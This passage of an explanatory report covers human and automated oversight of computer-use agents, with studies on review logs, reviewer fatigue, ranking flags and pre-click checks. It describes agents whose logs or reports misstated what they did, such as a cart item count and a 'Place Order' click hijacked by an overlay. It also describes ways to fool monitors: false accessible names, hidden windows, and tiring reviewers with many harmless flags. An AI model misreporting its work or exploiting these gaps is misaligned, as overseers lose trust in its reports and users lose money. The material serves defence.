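*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a case much like the invented purchase. One participant had an agent add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser had only two.

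In a later experiment by the same researchers, 12 other people judged whether an agent's answers were correct, using either the normal log or a new display with a checklist of requirements and links to the evidence. They were right 73% of the time with the normal log and 77% with the new display, which is not a meaningful difference. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the normal log.

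The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent was wrong to say it had met it. A review tool that puts a tick beside "clicked 'Start free trial'" could have the same effect.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) gave reviewers live copies of the pages an agent had relied on. The 14 participants checked eight answers each, half of them wrong. When the agent was wrong, participants reached the right answer in 17 of 28 cases with the full log and links to the sources, and in 19 of 28 with the live pages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but participants who answered correctly averaged 130 seconds with the live pages and 168 with the log.

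These experiments used questions that people could research again, and many did. A reviewer can't repeat a purchase so easily, and the live shop page may no longer show the label or price from the time of purchase.

Reading the agent's final summary is quicker but much less informative. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that the closing reports in 5,851 coding-agent sessions mentioned about one action in eleven. At that rate, the summary of a 60-click session would mention five or six clicks.

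Long lists of flags may also make reviewers less careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events, which are where their oversight matters most. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the effect of fatigue with this formula:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, n is the number of actions already reviewed, and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C set to 25, the chance falls to 20% after 65 reviews and stays there. In Turan's simulation of 125 coding-agent actions, dangerous actions got through 57% of the time when a reviewer with this capacity was asked about every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was asked about 64% of them.

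If the formula held for a reviewer reading all 1,201 flags in one sitting, the chance of catching the deceptive click would be about 23%. Turan assumed the shape of this curve and did not measure it on people, so the figure is only an illustration. The formula also suggests that a dishonest site could hide a deception by adding many harmless mismatches to tire the reviewer.

### Ranking flags by consequence

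The reviewer can begin with the clicks that could do the most harm. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists payments, deletions, handling passwords and other credentials, changing permissions, and messaging outsiders as actions that need explicit rules for oversight. If the deceptive click and 36 of the 1,200 harmless flags involve such actions, the reviewer would have 37 flags to read first, which would take less than 40 minutes. Under Turan's formula, the chance of catching the deceptive one would rise to about 96%.

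One way to decide where to stop reading flags is to use Turan's penalties, which are 1 for asking a person about an action and 50 for letting through an action that the system should have blocked. With these penalties, a flag is worth reading if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. The chance is 0.08% for a random flag from the full list and 2.7% for one of the 37. Turan chose these penalties, and a large payment could easily justify reading flags with a much lower chance of danger.

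The ranking fails if the program assesses consequences from the accessible name. A click that bought a subscription would go near the bottom of the list if the button's accessible name was "Start free trial". Vardanyan suggests having the tool block clicks on elements whose labels include "refund" or "delete" until someone confirms them. This safeguard has a similar weakness if the tool takes those labels from the accessibility tree, because a button that shows "Delete account" but has the accessible name "Save draft" would not be blocked.

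It is safer to rank clicks by what followed them, such as a charge, an order number or a deleted file. The program can also start from the order records and compare every purchase, flagged or not, with the user's request. This would find the toaster, which the label-in-name test misses.

### Checks before the click

Reviewing a log can't undo a payment. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and watched it as it ran.

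Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that human supervision helped agents avoid deceptive designs but narrowed the supervisors' attention and added to their mental load. In a study with 48 participants, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the form of supervision affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they could correct them.

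Software can check each click without tiring. The pre-click check in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, published in April 2026, compares a new screenshot with the one the agent used. On ten desktop tasks, the average delay between the screenshot and the action was 6.5 seconds, and the longest was 13.2. The check cancels the click if any of these conditions holds:

- **Near the click.** In a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target, a standard measure of image similarity is below 0.92, where 1 means identical. It was at least 0.97 in ordinary use.
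- **Elsewhere on the screen.** More than 0.2% of the pixels outside the square have changed noticeably.
- **New windows.** A window has opened with a word such as "security" or "alert" in its title.

The check cancelled the click in all 180 trials of two visible attacks. In 135 of them, a notice or window appeared after the screenshot. In the other 45, a hidden window rose to cover a "Place Order" button. The check cancelled no clicks in 30 trials without an attack, though with so few trials the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 10%.

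The screenshot comparison failed almost completely against a transparent layer that became active over the page after the screenshot. The two screenshots were identical, and 44 of 45 clicks sent the order form to the attacker's address. The agent reported that it had clicked "Place Order", which was the label on the screen. Jiang and colleagues' check for page changes would probably have caught this, because it also monitors elements' styles and positions.

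Small changes can fall below the thresholds. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels. Changing one digit of a price in ordinary text alters perhaps 100 to 200 pixels, so the check would probably miss the change unless the price was close to the button. It would also miss any `aria-label` that was wrong from the start, because it compares the screen only with an earlier view of it.

*Visual Confused Deputy* proposes a defence that examines the target itself. One part compares the area of the screenshot around the click with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. The other compares the agent's stated reasoning with examples of safe and dangerous intentions. In the basic version, the defence blocks the click if either part finds a problem.

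Liu and colleagues tested it on 260 screenshots of professional software, simulating one correct click and three wrong clicks on each. The best combination of the two parts caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones, so it missed about 98 of 780 wrong clicks and blocked about 29 of 260 correct ones.

The picture comparison can't detect a dangerous click on an ordinary-looking button. In 20 further cases with buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", it caught none of the dangerous clicks, while the check of the agent's reasoning caught all of them. For example, the reasoning check distinguished sending stolen passwords for a service from sending a weekly report.

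A false accessible name could make both parts fail. If a button reads "Start paid plan" but the agent receives the name "Start free trial", the agent's reasoning will be about a free trial and will look safe. So will the picture, unless the operator has stored that kind of button as restricted. Comparing the words in the crop with the recorded name would be a more direct check, and the consistency gate in the July 2026 experiment worked roughly that way.

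In the test, the defence blocked 11.2% of correct clicks. At that rate, it would stop about 6,700 harmless clicks in the operator's 1,000 sessions, more than five times the number that the label-in-name test would flag. Web shops differ from professional desktop software, so the real figure could be much lower or higher. An operator could limit the defence to payments and other serious actions, where an unnecessary interruption does less harm than a wrong click.
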